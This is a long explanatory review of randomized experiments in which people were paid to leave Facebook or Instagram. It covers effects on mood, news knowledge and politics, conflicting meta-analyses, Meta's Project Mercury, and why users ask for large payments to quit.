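If the election were the main reason people gained from leaving Facebook, those who saw more politics there should have gained more. But the gain was 0.059 SD whether people followed many political and civic pages or few. People who were more active in politics gained somewhat more than others (0.072 against 0.041 SD), but that difference could easily be due to chance. These results count against the election as the main explanation, though only an experiment at a politically quieter time could rule it out.

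### Who gained most

The gains seemed to vary with age and sex, in different ways on the two platforms. People aged 35 and over gained 0.083 SD from leaving Facebook, while younger adults gained 0.033 SD. On Instagram, women aged 18 to 24 gained 0.111 SD, women over 24 gained 0.040 SD, and men gained almost nothing.

The researchers call this analysis exploratory because they had not specified in their plan which groups they would compare on mood, so a large difference could be luck. For Instagram, the p-value for any difference among the four age-and-sex groups is 0.062, which narrowly misses the usual 0.05 threshold even before correcting for other comparisons. The result for young women matters because it matches a widespread concern about Instagram, and it would be a good hypothesis to test in a new experiment. If it is real, it does not extend to social media in general, since women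 under 35 gained only 0.024 SD from leaving Facebook, the smallest gain of any age-and-sex group in that experiment.

The larger samples did not confirm the hint from 2018 that leaving does more for people who are less happy to begin with. Less happy users gained slightly more than others on both platforms, but the differences were not significant. Heavier users had a larger estimated gain than lighter users on Instagram and a smaller one on Facebook, but neither difference was significant.

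Comparisons between heavy and light users were misleading again, but this time they made Facebook look less harmful than it did in the experiment. Average daily Facebook use was associated with mood only 0.03 SD lower, while in the experiment that much use lowered mood by an estimated 0.07 SD. Heavy and light Instagram users reported about the same mood, although people who left Instagram felt slightly better. Surveys that compare heavy and light users can therefore overstate or understate the harm, and adjusting for age, income and similar traits did not fix this.

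### The freed time went to other apps

Some participants accepted an extra payment to install software that recorded how long they used each app on their phones. About 29 percent of the Facebook sample and 25 percent of the Instagram sample provided usable records.

People who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on its app, but their total time on all apps fell by only 9 minutes. The other 28 minutes, about three-quarters of the time saved, went to other apps. People who left Instagram spent 20 fewer minutes a day on it, but their total app time did not detectably change, so they apparently spent all the time saved on other apps. People who left Facebook spent 4 more minutes a day on Instagram. The rest of the time was spread in small amounts over Twitter, Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube, web browsers and other apps. The software did not record television or other offline activity, so people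 who left Facebook may have spent some of the remaining 9 minutes on another screen.

The 0.041 SD estimate therefore compares mood on Instagram with mood on the apps that replaced it, not with life offline. The Facebook estimate is mostly the same kind of comparison. Suppose Dana leaves Instagram and watches YouTube for the same 20 minutes every evening. If both apps lower her mood equally, the experiment will find no effect, even if she would have been happier going for a walk. Allcott and Gentzkow point out that blocking a wider set of apps could have had larger effects.

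The result also casts doubt on the idea that people feel better because they put down their phones. David Lazer, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University he found it remarkable that people felt better even though they moved to other social media. The more likely explanation is something particular to Facebook and Instagram, such as what people see there or how they compare themselves with others, but the experiments did not test which of these was responsible.

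In 2018, by contrast, people who left Facebook reported spending less time on other social media as well. But people judge their screen time poorly, and the 2018 participants risked reactivating their accounts if they logged into other apps through Facebook. Participants in 2020 could log in that way without losing their payment. The pandemic may also have contributed by leaving people with fewer places to go. The phone records are better evidence of where time goes, although only a minority of participants agreed to be tracked.

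Meta later found similar switching in an experiment it ran for its defence against the US Federal Trade Commission, which accused the company of holding a monopoly. According to PPC Land's *Federal court dismisses FTC antitrust case against Meta*, the company recruited 6,000 people and paid some of them $4 for each hour they cut from their use of Facebook or Instagram. People who cut back on Facebook gave the largest share of the reallocated time to YouTube, followed by Instagram and TikTok. For those who cut back on Instagram, the order was YouTube, Facebook and TikTok. ProMarket notes that Snapchat, which the Commission counted as a direct competitor, gained less than TikTok or YouTube. Meta had an interest in the result because it needed to show that people treat these apps as substitutes, but the 2020 phone records showed a similar pattern.

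### Less news, and perhaps fewer false beliefs

The larger 2020 experiment confirmed the loss of news knowledge seen in 2018 but left open the possibility that Facebook also spreads false beliefs.

Allcott and colleagues measured knowledge with three sets of questions, including one on the candidates' positions and one that mixed recent news events with plausible invented ones. Leaving Facebook lowered scores on the news questions by 0.098 SD, clearly more than chance would explain. People who had left were less likely to know that undercover agents had foiled a plot to kidnap Michigan's governor, or that Amy Coney Barrett had joined the Supreme Court. They were more likely to believe, wrongly, that Donald Trump had stopped holding rallies because of Covid. For comparison, college graduates scored 0.54 SD higher than other people on the news questions.

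In the remaining set, people had to tell true statements from false claims circulating at the time. People who left Facebook did better by 0.042 SD. They were less likely to believe that millions of fraudulent ballots had been cast, that Hunter Biden's laptop proved his father had taken foreign bribes, or that Joe Biden was a pedophile. Their belief in the true statements did not change, so they had not simply become more doubtful of everything. But the improvement was not significant after correcting for the number of outcomes (0.13, against a threshold of 0.05).

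This result also conflicts with the 2018 study, in which people who left Facebook were, if anything, less certain that false stories were false. The two surveys used different stories, and those in 2020 included damaging accusations against a presidential candidate in the final weeks of a campaign. Facebook may spread such claims more effectively than corrections. The two results are uncertain and in opposite directions, so the effect on false beliefs is still unclear.

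Across all three sets of questions combined, leaving Facebook lowered knowledge by only 0.033 SD, which was not statistically significant, and leaving Instagram made no detectable difference. As in 2018, people did not make up for the lost news elsewhere. Those who left Facebook spent about one extra minute a day on news apps, but reported getting political information slightly less often overall, including from television. A user who left would lose some knowledge of events and might be better protected against false claims, though that benefit is unproven.

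### Politics beyond the news

The fall in polarization seen in 2018 did not reappear. The researchers could rule out an effect on policy views larger than 0.04 SD in either direction, for either platform, whereas the 2018 estimate was about 0.10 SD. The difference in warmth towards the two parties' supporters and candidates also barely changed. Allcott and colleagues suggest that in a presidential election people hear about politics from so many sources that losing one makes little difference. They also asked about different issues than in 2018.

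Deactivating Facebook reduced political participation by 0.167 SD, and deactivating Instagram reduced it by 0.090 SD. Most of the drop was in posting about politics and signing petitions online, partly because people can't post from a deactivated account. Voter turnout did not change in either self-reports or official records.

The most striking estimate is that leaving Facebook reduced support for Trump by as much as if 1.3 percent of his voters had switched to Biden. The estimate narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants' opinions of Trump hardly changed, and the researchers calculated that a shift that small would normally accompany less than a third of the estimated change in votes, so the true effect, if there is one, is probably smaller.

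### Using the platforms less afterwards

Meta's records also help to settle how much people cut back after returning. In 2018, participants' reports of this had differed from their phones' logs. From early November to the end of December, people who had been away for six weeks spent 23 percent less time on Facebook than the control group, and 15 percent less on Instagram.

The control group had also deactivated their accounts for a week, so these reductions come from the five additional weeks. The reductions lasted almost two months after the payments ended.

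## How far can the findings on mood be trusted?

In the two large American experiments, leaving Facebook improved mood by an estimated 0.06 to 0.09 standard deviations. Both took place in the weeks before a national election, and Allcott and Gentzkow worked on both. Other researchers have run similar experiments elsewhere and found effects in the same direction but of different sizes.

### Denmark, Texas, Bosnia and France

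| Place and year | People | Time away | Enforcement | Mood | News knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, published 2016 | 1,095 | 1 week | Daily reminders, no checks | Life satisfaction up 0.26 SD | Not tested |
| Texas, 2017 | About 1,765 at the start, fewer in the comparison | 1 week | Paid and checked | Less depressed | Less aware of politically slanted stories |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina, 2019 | A few hundred | 1 week | Paid | Happier | Lower |
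| France, 2022 | 2,246 | About 3 weeks | €80, accounts checked | Index up 0.05 SD | Political news down 0.07 SD |

The Danish experiment had the largest effect and the weakest enforcement. Morten Tromholt, a graduate student at the University of Copenhagen, recruited people through Facebook and asked a random group of them to stay off it for a week. According to The Copenhagen Post's *Danish research*, 86 percent of that group said they had managed it, and they were happier, less angry and less lonely than those who stayed. The gain in life satisfaction was more than twice the 0.12 SD that the 2018 American experiment found. Mad in America, a website about psychiatry, reported that heavy users and people prone to envying others on Facebook gained most. Tromholt took this to mean that people might only need to change how they use Facebook rather than quit it.

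A stricter experiment followed in 2017 with students at Texas A&M University. Participants named the payment they would want for a week without Facebook, and the comparison included only those who asked for less than a random offer of at most $30. Of the students who had to leave, three logged in briefly to run a student organisation's account, and the rest stayed off all week. The students who left spent 1.7 fewer hours a day on Facebook and reported feeling less depressed, but the effect on their life satisfaction was smaller than in Denmark. They also followed the news less and were less likely to recognise stories from politically slanted outlets, although their scores on mainstream headlines did not detectably change.

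In *Testing the Effects of Facebook Usage in an Ethnically Polarized Setting*, Ašimović, Nagler and colleagues (2021) paid people in Bosnia and Herzegovina to leave Facebook around 11 July 2019. They deliberately chose a tense week, when the country commemorated the genocide of 8,372 Bosnian Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica. People who left were happier and less informed than those who stayed, as in the United States, but they also thought less of other ethnic groups, which the researchers had not expected. One possible reason is that people on Facebook saw members of other groups expressing contrition, while those who had left talked mostly with people of their own ethnicity. If the effect is real, leaving Facebook did harm that would not be measured by a mood survey. However, Ašimović, Nagler and Tucker (2023) found no detectable effect on ethnic attitudes when they repeated the experiment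 in Cyprus, in *Replicating the effects of Facebook deactivation in an ethnically polarized setting*. FORRT, a project that catalogues replications, lists the outcome as mixed.

The French experiment is the most informative of the four because it was large and tested two versions of deactivation. For *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* (2024), Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues paid 1,117 people to leave Facebook during the 2022 presidential election, until the day after the second round of voting. The polling firm Ipsos checked their accounts and sent reminders to anyone who had come back. About half of those who left also received four messages with advice on the addictiveness of social media, privacy, misinformation and civility.

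Among people who left Facebook without receiving the messages, well-being rose by 0.05 standard deviations. They became worse at recognising true political headlines but no worse at rejecting invented ones, and their knowledge of sports and entertainment did not change. Arceneaux and colleagues think people who do not look for political news learn it on Facebook when friends post about it.

The 0.05 SD is the difference between everyone the researchers asked to leave and everyone they did not, whether or not people complied. Midway through, only 38 percent of the group that left without messages said they never checked their Facebook feed. If the other 62 percent had gained nothing, the effect on people who actually left would be 0.05 / 0.38, or about 0.13 SD. That is probably too high, because many of the others had cut back. Ipsos was also checking their accounts, so some may have stayed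 off Facebook but answered about their usual habits.

There are also reasons to doubt the French estimate. People who left and received the messages had no significant gain in well-being, although they had given up Facebook too. The team calculated that the experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.14 SD, yet the estimated effect was only 0.05 SD, with a p-value of 0.007. Adjusting for people's earlier answers makes an estimate more precise, but rarely by that much. The French result supports the American ones, but not as firmly as its p-value suggests.

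### Asking people to use less

Many trials rely on participants to limit their own social media use. In a widely cited trial from 2018, Melissa Hunt and colleagues asked students at the University of Pennsylvania to limit Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat to 10 minutes each per day. Loneliness fell, as did depression among students who started with high levels of it, but most other measures did not change.

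Bradley, Howard and colleagues tried to reproduce the benefits in four experiments with 873 young adults, and found no meaningful benefit for well-being in any of them. Their paper is due to appear in *Clinical Psychological Science*, and the Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being* describes the results. In the first three experiments, participants sent in screenshots of their iPhones' usage records, which showed an average of nearly three hours of social media a day at the start. The researchers asked some of them to keep to a limit, usually 30 minutes a day, for three weeks. Of the 346 people with a limit who provided later data, only 10 percent kept to 30 minutes in even one week. In the fourth experiment, the researchers raised the limit to 60 minutes and sent daily reminders, but more than half the people with a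 limit still exceeded it on all 21 days, and only two kept to it every day.

These results do not contradict the deactivation experiments, because people with a limit used social media only slightly less than everyone else. In the fourth experiment, even the difference in use was not statistically significant. Suppose that leaving completely improves mood by 0.06 SD. A deactivation experiment that raises the share of time off social media by 90 percentage points should then find a difference of 0.054 SD between the groups. If a limit reduces use by only a tenth as much as a full break, and the benefit shrinks in proportion, the difference will be 0.006 SD. Researchers would need more than 400,000 people in each group to detect it reliably.

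Keeping to a daily limit is also a different task from staying off social media entirely. Someone who deactivates her account decides once, and finds it closed the next time she reaches for her phone. Someone with a limit has to stop every day, often in the middle of something, while the notifications keep coming. Bradley's experiments are good evidence about the effect of asking young adults to use social media less, which matters to anyone thinking of giving that advice, but they provide little evidence about the effect of actually using it less.

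Howard, the senior researcher, sees no reason to expect a limit to work for people who are not especially motivated to change. People distressed by social media may respond differently. *Limiting social media to one hour a day reduces loneliness* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a trial in which a one-hour limit made young adults with symptoms of depression and anxiety less lonely.

### Why the reviews disagree

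A meta-analysis combines the results of many trials into one average. In recent meta-analyses of breaks from social media, the average effect ranges from zero to more than a third of a standard deviation.

Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University and a leading sceptic, combined 27 experiments in 2024 and concluded that their average effect was no different from zero. Zach Rausch and Jonathan Haidt, who argue that social media harms young people's mental health, replied in *The Fundamental Flaws of The Only Meta-Analysis of Social Media Reduction Experiments* (After Babel) that five types of error all pushed his result towards zero.

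Thrul, Devkota and colleagues (2025), in *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits*, found a simpler explanation in Ferguson's data. They removed seven studies that had not asked people to cut back or abstain, and divided the rest by the length of the break. Breaks of less than a week worsened mental health by 0.175 SD, while breaks of a week or longer improved it by 0.156 SD. Combining the two groups would make it look as if breaks had no effect. The pattern is plausible, since people may miss social media for the first few days before they get used to being without it. But it comes from only about 20 studies and needs confirming in new ones.

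At least one review besides Ferguson's has found no effect. *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (Lemahieu, Vander Zwalmen and colleagues, 2025) covered only trials of complete abstinence and found no significant change in positive feelings, negative feelings or life satisfaction. *The effects of social media restriction* (Burnell, Meter and colleagues, 2025) included trials of partial limits and found a small benefit, which Burnell and colleagues considered only weak support for restricting use. *Am I Happier Without You?* (Liu, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) also found a small benefit, across 20 trials. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) covered only depression. The newest review, *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health*, is a preprint from June 2026 and found the highest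 average effect on well-being.

| Review | Studies | People | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemahieu and colleagues | 10 | 4,674 | None significant |
| Burnell and colleagues | 32 | 5,544 | Well-being 0.17 SD |
| May and colleagues | 10 | 1,491 | Depression 0.25 SD |
| *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* | 35 | 7,160 | Depression 0.22 SD, anxiety 0.19 SD, well-being 0.36 SD |

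The reviews disagree partly because of which outcomes they counted. An intervention can reduce depression without making people more satisfied with their lives, and a review that averages all outcomes will miss the difference. May and colleagues found that limiting social media use had twice the effect of complete abstinence, although the difference could easily be due to chance. If the difference is real, it would help explain why the review of abstinence alone found no effect.

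The size of the trials matters more. The trials in Burnell's review averaged about 170 participants. If researchers split 170 people into two groups and compare their final scores, the result is statistically significant only when the groups differ by at least about 0.3 SD. When the true effect is much smaller than that, the trials that reach significance are mostly those in which chance exaggerated it. If journals prefer to publish these trials, the published average will be too high. May and colleagues tested for this and lowered their estimate only slightly, from 0.28 to 0.25 SD, but such tests detect little with only ten trials. The team also recorded whether each trial's analysis included people who broke the rules. Leaving these people out weakens the comparison, because people who find a break unpleasant are the most likely to give it up.

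By contrast, the 2020 Facebook experiment had almost three times as many participants as all 35 studies in the 2026 preprint together, and its estimate was about a third of Burnell's average. An experiment that large is much less likely to exaggerate an effect by chance, and the team would have published the result either way.

The small trials may still have found an effect that the large ones missed. Burnell's participants had an average age of 23, and 70 percent were women. In the 2020 experiments, the largest estimated gain was also among young women, in the group that left Instagram. Some of the small trials also restricted several platforms at once, which makes it harder to switch to another app. May and colleagues expected this to increase the benefit and found no sign that it did, but they had only ten trials to compare.

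The 2026 preprint goes much further, estimating that a short-term worldwide reduction in social media use could prevent 17.5 percent of cases of depressive symptoms. The estimate takes an average from trials that mostly lasted one to three weeks and involved college-age people, and applies it to the whole world. Results on several outcomes also varied between trials by far more than chance would explain, so the average is a poor guide to what would happen elsewhere.

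### Project Mercury

Meta ran its own deactivation study and did not publish it. The study became public in November 2025 through court filings in a lawsuit by US school districts against Meta and other social media companies. *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), a Reuters report carried by Insurance Journal, reports that Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020 on the study, code-named "Project Mercury". According to internal documents, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison.

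The filings allege that Meta then called off further work and internally dismissed the findings as tainted by media coverage of the company. They also quote an employee who defended the findings (Carrier Management, 2025). The school districts accuse Meta of lying to Congress about what it knew (LegalReader, *Lawsuit*, 2025).

Meta disputes these allegations. According to The American Bazaar, the company says it stopped the project because the method was flawed and the results were inconclusive. Meta's communications director, Andy Stone, argued that the people who felt better after stopping already believed Facebook was bad for them. Fast Company quoted his view that the study matches the published deactivation experiments but "doesn’t show anything about the actual effect of using the platform".

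Press accounts of the filings give the direction of the effects but not their size or the number of participants, and the plaintiffs chose which documents to quote. Project Mercury therefore cannot narrow the range of plausible effects. It does add one more study in which people reported feeling better, a result that Meta does not dispute but explains differently.

### Did people feel better because they expected to?

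In a randomized experiment, people who believe Facebook is bad for them are about equally common among those who leave and those who stay, so the belief alone cannot create a difference between the groups. But people who hold that belief might feel better during a break, or say they do, only because they expect to. Or they might be right about Facebook, and the benefit is real. Stone's argument works only if the first explanation is true.

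That explanation is a serious possibility. Discover's *If You Want to Be Happy, Quit Facebook?* raised it about the Danish experiment, in which participants knew which group they were in and reported their own mood. José César Perales, a psychologist at the University of Granada, made the same point about the whole field in Science Media Centre Spain's *A study claims that social media bans for teenagers lack evidence* (2026).

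The French experiment offers some of the best evidence against the idea that expectations produced the gain in mood. One of its messages told people who had left Facebook that social media can be addictive and bad for their mental health, which should have increased the gain if expectations were the cause. But people who received the messages reported no greater well-being than those who left without them and, if anything, more anxiety and boredom.

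Other results also suggest that participants were not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. In 2018, people who suspected that the researchers wanted to show harm did not report larger benefits than other participants. Loneliness hardly changed in that experiment, although someone trying to give the expected answer would surely have reported being less lonely. When students in Texas first described their mood, they did not know they would answer the same questions again, so they had no reason to make their first answers gloomier.

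These tests can rule out a large expectation effect but not one of a few hundredths of an SD, which could account for much of a 0.06 SD gain. The Danish result is more open to doubt than the others because Tromholt neither disguised the study's purpose nor checked what participants did.

### Volunteers

People who volunteer may already want to leave Facebook. The 2018 team's neutral advertisement reduced this risk, but both American experiments and all those in the table above included only people who agreed to leave, usually for a modest payment. The French researchers point out that they cannot know how anyone else would have responded.

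Everyone in both groups had agreed to the same terms, so this does not bias the comparison between them, but it does limit who the result applies to. Someone who would refuse $100 to leave Facebook for a month may get more out of it than the participants did, and could feel worse without it. The best available evidence comes from the 2018 sample, in which people who had asked for more money gained about as much as people who had asked for less. That makes it reasonable to extend the result to someone who wants $120, but not to someone who wants $1,000.

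The restriction matters less for whether people keep using things that make them feel worse, because the same participants who felt better without Facebook in 2018 went back to it.

The experiments don't support conclusions about children. A 2026 review by Monika Lind and colleagues covered 40 randomized experiments on restricting social media, and none included anyone under 16, according to ScienceBlog.

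### Short breaks

The longest of the large experiments lasted six weeks. A break that short could make leaving look better than it is if people enjoy the novelty. It could also make leaving look worse. Natalia Martín-María, a psychologist at the Autonomous University of Madrid, suggested to the Science Media Centre that a month may be long enough to feel the loss of social media but too short for the benefits to appear. Arceneaux and colleagues add that people who know they are going back have little reason to build new habits.

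The evidence on how long a break should last is inconsistent. Thrul and colleagues found the best results at around three weeks, and the 2026 preprint found larger effects on depression in longer trials. In France, negative feelings fell only towards the end, if they fell at all. But Burnell, May and Lemahieu, each with colleagues, found no consistent relationship between the length of a break and its benefit. The six-week experiment of 2020 also found a smaller gain than the four-week one of 2018. The estimates describe breaks of a few weeks, and nobody has tested whether the gain would grow or fade over a year.

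### Leaving alone

Participants left Facebook while their friends, clubs and colleagues stayed on it. *Ten Myths About the Effect of Social Media Use on Well-Being* lists what they can lose, including the information and support of online communities, and news from offline groups that expect their members to be on the platform. An experiment on scattered individuals measures the benefit of leaving minus these losses. If everyone in Dana's parents' group left together, she would not miss the notice about the school trip, because the parents would send it some other way. The gain from leaving together could therefore be larger than 0.06 SD, or smaller if people missed a shared meeting place that nothing replaced.

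The experiments measure the right thing for someone deciding whether to quit Facebook by herself, since her friends would stay on it, as the participants' friends did. The results are less useful to a government considering a ban. Arceneaux and colleagues propose paying whole groups of friends to leave, which would show how much the losses from leaving alone matter.

### Averages that hide opposite effects

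If 60 percent of people gained 0.3 SD and the other 40 percent lost 0.3 SD, the average gain would be 0.06 SD. Leaving would be good advice for most people but bad for a large minority. Participants' accounts make such a split plausible. Howard also argues that losing access affects people very differently, because some use social media for entertainment and others to keep up friendships.

Lind and colleagues report that 40 percent of experiments found that leaving social media had no effect or a harmful one, such as lower life satisfaction or more loneliness. Some of the team have ties to social media companies, though that does not make the count wrong. But the count is weak evidence that leaving harms some people. Even if leaving improved everyone's mood by 0.06 SD, about a third of trials with 170 participants would find by chance that it made people feel worse.

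Researchers have looked for a group that reliably feels worse after leaving social media and have not found one. In the 2018 and 2020 experiments, they compared participants by age, sex, initial mood and amount of use, and the gains differed less than one might expect. Leaving is therefore unlikely to do serious harm to any large group that a survey can easily identify. It may still harm people who differ in less visible ways, such as the 2018 participant who relied on Facebook for company. A better test would have the same people leave and return several times, to show whether the same individuals feel worse each time.

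### What size of effect is credible?

For adults willing to leave Facebook for a modest payment, the average gain in mood over a few weeks is probably between 0.03 and 0.10 SD, with 0.05 or 0.06 the most likely value. The 2020 experiment provides most of the evidence for this range. Arceneaux and colleagues estimated 0.05 SD by pooling the earlier deactivation experiments with their own, before the 2020 results on mood came out. On the seven-point happiness scale used in 2018, the range equals 5 to 15 people in 100 moving up one point. If expectations account for some of the gain, the true effect is in the lower part of the range or slightly below it.

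For Instagram, the evidence comes mainly from one experiment and is compatible with anything from almost no effect to a gain of about 0.07 SD. Young women might gain 0.1 to 0.2 SD, as might people who are already distressed and manage to cut back on several platforms at once, but the evidence for this comes from small trials and exploratory comparisons. For adult Facebook users in general, an average loss is very unlikely, and so is an average gain as large as the 0.27 SD from a typical psychological programme.

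## If leaving improves mood, why do people ask so much money to leave?

People who spent four weeks without Facebook in 2018 felt slightly better, but most had wanted a substantial payment to leave. Allcott and colleagues found a median asking price (willingness to accept) of $100. Almost one person in five asked for more than $500, which raised the mean to $203 even with every price above $1,000 counted as $1,000.

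When the researchers weighted the sample to resemble American Facebook users, the median stayed at $100 and the mean fell to $180. Multiplying the mean by the number of users gives a standard estimate of consumer surplus:

$180 × 172 million users ≈ $31 billion for four weeks

Participants reported using Facebook for 75 minutes a day at the start, or 35 hours in four weeks, so the median price of $100 was just under $3 an hour. That is a small amount, but it is still odd to want any payment for giving up something that lowers one's mood. Perhaps Facebook has benefits that mood surveys don't measure, or people wrongly expect to miss it. They may also be unwilling to leave while everyone they know stays.

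### How much the prices vary

Other studies have produced quite different prices, most of them lower.

| People | Time away from Facebook | Price |
|---|---|---|
| US users, 2018 experiment | 4 weeks | Median $100, mean $203 |
| US online panel, nationally representative | 1 month | Mean $48 |
| European students | 1 month | Median $175 |
| US online workers, no real money involved | 1 month | Median $59 |
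| Texas students, 2017 experiment | 1 week | Mean $67 |
| Students at a Midwestern college | 1 week | Mean $37 |

The Midwestern students' auction also covered shorter breaks. Their average bid was $4.17 for one day and $37 for a week, or $5.29 per day, according to Tufts Now's *Cost to Walk Away from Facebook for a Year?* (2018). People may ask more per day for longer breaks because they can put off a message until tomorrow but not until next month. Multiplying the price of a week by 52 is therefore a risky way to estimate the value of a year.

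Enforcement also affects the price people ask. As Allcott and colleagues point out, people in the national panel knew that the researchers would carry out the choices of only one respondent in 200, and could check compliance only with that person's permission. One of the ten people selected gave permission. People who don't expect to be held to a deal can accept a low price for it. In the 2018 experiment, the price may have been too high, because some participants expected to give up other apps they opened with their Facebook login.

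### Did four weeks away change the price?

If people ask for $100 to leave Facebook because they overestimate how much they will miss it, a month without it should lower their price. To test this, Allcott and colleagues asked participants for their price three times.

| When they asked | Which weeks the price covered | What participants knew |
|---|---|---|
| 11 October, before the offer | Weeks 1 to 4 | Not yet whether they would be paid to leave |
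| 11 October, just after the offer | Weeks 5 to 8 | Whether they would be away in weeks 1 to 4 |
| 8 November | Weeks 5 to 8 | What weeks 1 to 4 had been like |

The last two questions cover the same four weeks, so different answers show that people had revised their view. To encourage honest answers to both, the researchers told participants that they would be held to either their October or their November answer, with a 50 percent chance of each.

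People could also change their minds for reasons unrelated to the break. The control group's price rose between October and November, and some participants explained that they didn't want to be off Facebook over Thanksgiving, which they may not have thought of in October. The researchers therefore subtracted the control group's change from the treatment group's, a method called difference-in-differences:

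effect of time away = (November price − October price) in treatment − (November price − October price) in control

Suppose the average price asked by those who left fell from $100 to $90, while the control group's rose from $60 to $65. The effect would be −$10 − $5 = −$15. The actual effect was −$14 or −$18, depending on how the researchers capped the highest prices. The drop was about 14 percent of what the treatment group had asked in October.

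In October, people who knew they were about to spend four weeks off Facebook could have predicted that they would get used to it, and asked for less money to stay off for the following four weeks. The 14 percent therefore measures only the change they did not expect. They may have wrongly expected to miss Facebook as much as ever (projection bias), or they may have learned what a month without it was like.

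The $102 offer complicates this result. Just after seeing it, the treatment group asked for much more to stay away in weeks 5 to 8 than they had asked minutes earlier for weeks 1 to 4. The control group, whose offer was zero, showed no jump. Part of the increase makes sense, since some people explained that staying away for eight weeks in a row would require far more elaborate arrangements with friends and colleagues than four. But their comments also suggested anchoring, in which people give answers closer to a number they have just seen. A person who would have asked for $70 may ask for $100 after learning that the researchers are paying $102.

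If the anchor raised the October and November answers equally, it cancels out. If it had partly worn off by November, the treatment group's price would have fallen even if they had learned nothing from a month away, and the true effect would be smaller than $14. The researchers considered asking the second question before revealing the offer, but then the anchor would have affected only the November answer, which would certainly have distorted the result.

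In either case, people still asked for most of the original price after a month of deactivation. Taking 14 percent off the $31 billion would leave about $27 billion. That calculation assumes that people who wanted more than $102, and so were not in the comparison, would have revised their prices by the same proportion.

### A higher price after a week away in Texas

The 2017 experiment, which took Texas students off Facebook for a week, found the opposite. Those who had been away valued another week of Facebook more highly afterwards. The increase was not significant at the 5 percent level after correcting for the number of outcomes, so it may be due to chance. But there was no sign that feeling less depressed led the students to ask for less money, as one would expect if people learn from a break that Facebook is bad for them.

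The researchers suggest that the students had fallen behind on news and messages, or that Facebook is addictive. A week may be long enough to build up a backlog but too short to get used to being without Facebook, which would reconcile the Texas result with the fall after four weeks. This is only a guess, because neither experiment varied the length of the break.

The Texas price also appears in two very different versions. The published paper puts the value of a week at $67, but Allcott and colleagues, citing a 2018 draft, give a median of $15 and a mean of $25. The difference more likely reflects a change in how the researchers analysed the prices than a restriction of the lower figures to students who could take part. Those students all asked for less than $30, so with a median of $15 their mean could not be above $22.50. The published figure includes every student, even one who asked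 for $2,153, and adjusts for people's attitudes to risk. A few very high requests can raise a mean considerably without changing the median.

### Benefits that mood surveys leave out

A woman who uses Facebook to run a charity may find it tiresome and still be right to want $100 before she gives it up. Allcott and colleagues' participants described many such uses, including organising an activist group and, for people who were otherwise isolated, having a social life. Participants also knew less about the news after a month off Facebook. Surveys about happiness and anxiety reflect these losses only as far as they make people unhappy. Allcott and colleagues cite research by Daniel Benjamin and others, who found that such surveys measure only part of what people pursue when they make decisions.

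If this explanation is right, people should still ask a high price after trying life without Facebook, and they did. Their return to Facebook also fits the explanation. But a persistently high price does not show which benefits they want to be compensated for. Someone who returns for her activist group and someone who returns out of habit could both lower their price from $100 to $86. A more direct test would have people set separate prices for the news feed and for their groups. If mood surveys overlook important benefits, most of the $100 should be for the groups.

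### Wrong guesses about life without Facebook

People make mistakes about how Facebook affects them. In a 2014 experiment by Sagioglou and Greitemeyer, which Allcott and colleagues cite, participants predicted that 20 minutes on Facebook would make them feel better, but people randomly assigned to spend 20 minutes on it felt worse. Two-thirds of the 2018 participants had also agreed beforehand that people who used Facebook less wouldn't miss it, but they may not have applied this general view to themselves when they named a price.

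The price people asked fell by only 14 percent after a month's experience of leaving, which suggests that mistaken expectations account for a small part of it. They could account for more if people had trouble learning from the month. Leaving raised average happiness by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale. The experiment could detect that change by comparing hundreds of people, but few of them could have noticed it in themselves, let alone worked out its cause. Someone who felt slightly better in November might have credited her new job.

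People also have no reason to revise their price after leaving if they never based it on a forecast of how they would feel. If Dana asks for $80 because it sounds like a reasonable fee for a month's inconvenience, a pleasant month gives her no reason to ask for a different amount.

### The cost of leaving alone

The remaining explanation is that people want money because they would be leaving by themselves. Suppose Dana would be happiest if Facebook did not exist, and call the value of that situation to her zero. Now that the other parents use it, she uses it too and is $20 worse off than if it had never existed. Being the only parent without it would be worse still, at −$100. Her price for leaving alone is the difference between the two:

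price for leaving alone = value of using it while others do − value of being left out
= −$20 − (−$100) = $80

A researcher who sees only the $80 would conclude that Facebook benefits Dana, although she would pay $20 for it not to exist. Bursztyn and colleagues, whose paper appeared in the *American Economic Review* in December 2025, call this a product market trap. It can arise even if nobody is addicted or mistaken, because Dana is better off staying as long as everyone else does.

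Bursztyn and colleagues tested whether real users are in this position by running online experiments in summer 2023 with more than 1,000 American college students. Their main analysis covers 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. After practising with questions about the ride-hailing app Uber, the students answered three sets of questions, each about a four-week period.

The researchers first measured how much each student would have to be paid to leave on her own. She saw a series of offers and chose between taking the money and keeping her account, until the researchers had narrowed her price to a range of $20. In a second set of offers, she made the same kind of choice but had to imagine that the researchers were also paying every other participating student at her university to leave.

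The third set was about the platform itself. The student first chose, with no payment to her either way, between having all participating students at her university leave, including her, and having them all stay. If she chose to have everyone leave, the researchers offered her money to have everyone stay, and raised or lowered it to find out how much she would turn down. If she chose to have everyone stay, they looked for the payment that would change her mind. They told her that the other students would receive just enough to make up for their own loss, so she didn't have to worry about making them worse off.

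### What the students answered

| | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Average price for leaving alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average price if other students are also being paid to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount they would pay to have everyone leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would rather have everyone leave | 60% | 46% |
| Share who would prefer a world without the platform | 33% | 57% |

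About 90 percent of TikTok and Instagram users wanted money to leave on their own, so by the usual measure both platforms benefit their users. But the average user was willing to pay for everyone to leave together. Students who didn't use the platforms felt more strongly about this. Among those not on TikTok, 83 percent wanted everyone else off it, and they would have paid $65 on average. For Instagram, the figures were 56 percent and $39, but they came from only 25 people.

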